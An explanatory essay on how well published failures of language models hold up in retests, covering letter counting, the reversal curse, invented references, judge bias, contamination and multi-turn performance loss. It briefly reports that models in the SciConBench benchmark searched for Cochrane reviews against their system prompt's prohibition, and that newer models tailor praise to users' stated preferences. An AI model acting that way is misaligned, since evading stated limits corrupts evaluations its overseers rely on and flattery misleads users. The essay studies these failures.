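The software that prepares text for a model might split "strawberry" into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". It replaces each token with an identification number, which the model uses to look up a learned list of numbers. The identification number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. The model can learn this only from text that spells words out, such as spelling lessons and word games, which is much rarer than text about strawberries. If the model answers straight away, it also has to add the r's in the three tokens (one, zero and two) in a single round of computation.

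Counting a letter in "strawberry" is much easier if the model first writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y". Each letter is then usually its own token, and the model can keep a running count in the text. DeepSeek-R1 used this method to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The method works for almost any word, and developers now train many models to write out such reasoning before answering.

More training on spelled-out words, or letting the model run a short program to count the letters, would also help with other words. But a model could get this question right by learning from the web that the answer is "three", and it would still miscount other words.

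### Facts learned in one direction

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that needs "B is A". Researchers call this the reversal curse. For example, suppose the training text states that the organist Marta Ellingvik was taught by Olav Brandrud (both people are invented). The model may correctly answer who taught Ellingvik but be unable to say whom Brandrud taught.

This follows from next-token prediction. Training on "Marta Ellingvik's teacher was Olav Brandrud" raises one probability and does little for another:

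- P(Olav Brandrud | "Marta Ellingvik's teacher was") goes up.
- P(Marta Ellingvik | "Olav Brandrud taught") hardly changes.

When the model predicts "Brandrud", it has already read Ellingvik's name, so training on the sentence strengthens the association from her name to his. The model never has to predict her name after reading his. A database that stored both names in one row would let a user search by either. ROME's edits to the Space Needle's location also worked in only one direction, and the reverse statement needed a separate edit.

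The curse applies mainly to facts that the model recalls from its weights. If the sentence about Brandrud is in the prompt, the model can usually answer in both directions, because its attention layers can connect the two names. Search can therefore avoid the problem. So can training text that states the fact both ways. Such text is common for famous people, and a developer could create it for others. A reasoning model can also list possible pupils and recall who taught each one, but this works only if the list includes Ellingvik.

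None of these remedies changes how the model learns from a sentence, which may be why the reversal curse has weakened but not disappeared. Queen and Zou count it among the structural limits of language models, along with trouble answering two-hop questions, which require the model to connect two facts, such as who is married to the British prime minister.

### Invented packages and obscure subjects

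Models also still hallucinate in niche subjects, though less than before. Kalai and colleagues' theory would predict these errors, because many facts in such subjects appear only once in the training text.

The finding that models invent software packages has only weakened, while the finding that they invent references no longer holds. This is a more surprising case because both errors are false names that a program could check against a public list, so the same training might be expected to remove both. The prompts could explain the difference, since Walters and Wilder asked about well-known subjects. But the difference also suggests that invented names may not be a single class of error that a developer can fix at once.

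### Judges, praise and random numbers

Language models used as judges tend to rate their own text higher than other models' text, and this bias has grown stronger. It could distort published error rates if the judge and the tested model are the same or closely related. A judge that checks single claims against web pages, as OpenAI's does in its factuality tests, is probably less prone to this bias than one that ranks essays.

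In an apparent contradiction, the preference for abstracts written by AI has reversed in the fitted trend. This may be because newer judges rate the prose of older models poorly while still rating their own highly. If the retest reused the original abstracts, the judges were comparing human writing with that of models several generations old.

The results on sycophancy are also mixed. Newer models have largely stopped abandoning a right answer when a user challenges it, but they now adjust their praise to the user's stated preferences more than the models in the original paper did. The first change matters more for factual errors, because users can no longer talk a model out of a correct date as easily. It may also have been easier to make, since developers can check a date against a source but have no similar way to check how much praise a poem deserves.

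The third effect that grew stronger, a bias in choosing random numbers, has little to do with truth. If someone asks a model for a random number from 1 to 10, each number should come up about 10% of the time, but the model learned from text by people, who have favorite numbers. Later training that rewards one best answer may concentrate the probability on even fewer numbers. That concentration is useful for a question such as Bach's birthday, where only one answer is right, so more consistent factual answers and worse random numbers could have the same cause.

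### Questions that models may have seen before

Queen and Zou reused published prompts so that only the models would differ from the original tests. The drawback is contamination, meaning that a model may have been trained on a test question or its answer. The strawberry question has appeared in many articles and posts, often with the answer. A model could therefore reply correctly because it can count letters or because it has memorized "three", and the reply alone doesn't show which.

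Contamination matters less for tests without a short right answer. A model can't memorize how to choose random numbers evenly, and a paper that lists fake references doesn't supply real ones. Contamination also can't easily explain the failures that persist. The papers on self-preference in model judges were just as public as those on counting letters, yet the effect grew.

A model that can search may find the answers during the test. *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung, 2026) describes SciConBench, a benchmark of about 9,110 scientific questions whose answers come from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic surveys of medical evidence. The models were supposed to find and weigh the studies themselves, but logs showed that they looked for the Cochrane reviews, even though their system prompt prohibited this. The benchmark's designers keep adding questions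 from new reviews, which helps against memorized answers, but a model with web access can still find a review as soon as it is online.

Changing the question is a better check on an old failure than repeating it. For letter counting, a tester could misspell the word as "strawberrry", which has four r's. A model that had memorized the usual answer would still reply "three". For the reversal curse, a tester could train a model on newly invented facts and ask about them in both directions, so that no published text could supply the answers.

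A small change in the questions can change how a result is interpreted, as critics showed in 2023 by adding composite numbers to Chen and colleagues' prime-number test. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) named three hard problems in testing language models: contamination, sensitivity to prompt wording, and whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

All three problems apply to a retest of fifty findings. The original researchers wrote their prompts for older models, and a newer model might pass with the original wording and fail with another. The answer key can also go out of date. If a set of questions from early 2023 gives China as the most populous country, a model that correctly answers "India" will be marked wrong. An outdated answer key would make newer models look worse, while contamination usually makes them look better.

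### Retests with less improvement

Other researchers who repeated old tests found failures that had barely changed. In one test by Philippe Laban and his colleagues, a user gives a model the details of a task over several messages instead of all at once. The tasks included programming, mathematics and summarizing. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that spreading out the details reduced performance by 39% in earlier models and still reduced it by 33% in models from GPT-5 onward.

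On Queen and Zou's scale that would be an e of about 0.85, far from expiry. But they list a related failure, in which instructions are spread over several turns, among the weakened findings. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming tasks. Laban suspects the loss is greater with real users, who change their minds more than his simulated users did.

The Brighter Side's *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* describes a test in which Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers. They asked every question ten times in 2024, and again in 2025 with a newer model, GPT-5 mini.

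| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses judged correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Unsupported hypotheses recognized | 13.6% | 16.4% |

The last row shows that ChatGPT still accepted about five out of six hypotheses that the research did not support. It could have been right 80% of the time in 2025 despite these errors only if the research supported at least 76% of the hypotheses. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore have done about as well as ChatGPT did in 2024. GPT-5 mini is a small model, so a larger one might have improved more.

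In a study published in *Royal Society Open Science* in April 2025, Uwe Peters and his colleagues examined 4,900 research summaries written by ten models. The summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to claim more than the research supported, and newer models did this more often than older ones, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. Asking for accuracy doubled the rate of overgeneralization, except in Anthropic's Claude models, which did well throughout. These results may also be out of date by now.

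### Publishing before the results go stale

According to UA.News, Maxim Topaz, who audited references in medical papers, cautioned in *Nature*'s report that invented references have still become more common since 2023. Queen's lesson from the study was that users should not have overly fixed ideas about what these systems can and can't do.

The researchers published the study themselves, as an interactive web page, without peer review. The scientist Stephen Turner defended that choice in a blog post about Queen and Zou, arguing that months of review might have made the results out of date. He contrasted it with a journal article from April 2026 that compared students with "generative AI" but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, similarly complained in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026)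 that a new system can invalidate a result within a week of its publication.

Speed is a good reason to publish before peer review, but reviewers could still check how the researchers chose the fifty findings, defined each effect and fitted the trends. Those choices determine how many findings count as expired. That number could fall if the threshold were a tenth instead of a fifth, or rise if it were a third.

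### Targeted fixes and general improvement

Even a flawless retest would not show why a failure went away. The cause could be a targeted fix, in which the developer learns of the failure and trains the model on examples of it or adds a rule. It could also be general improvement, in which a change made for other reasons, such as training the model to reason step by step, also removes the failure. Finlayson told Axios that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems", which suggests that targeted fixes are common. But he was describing the companies' general priorities, not why any particular failure went away.

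Some of the retest results hint at general improvement. Counting letters and doing arithmetic in unusual number bases both become easier when a model writes out its working, and both failures disappeared. Models also quickly stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic, which suggests the same explanation. Six weeks is enough time to fine-tune a model, but developers were already paying for the unnecessary tokens, so they had a reason to cut them before the paper appeared.

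Trends across eight developers smooth out sudden changes at any one company, so they are poorly suited to showing whether a developer fixed a famous question or improved its model more generally. Testers could learn more by comparing successive models from the same developer on a famous failure and on similar tasks that have attracted no publicity. If a new version suddenly counts the r's in "strawberry" correctly but still can't name the fifth letter of "cathedral" or spell the word backwards, the developer has probably fixed the "strawberry" question specifically. If it improves on all of these tasks together, a general improvement is more likely.

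General improvement should carry over to more questions than a targeted fix, but it doesn't necessarily last longer. A model that counts letters correctly only when it writes them out can fail again if the product switches to a faster mode that answers immediately. A targeted fix can also fail in a later version if the developer drops the relevant examples from training and no longer tests for the problem.
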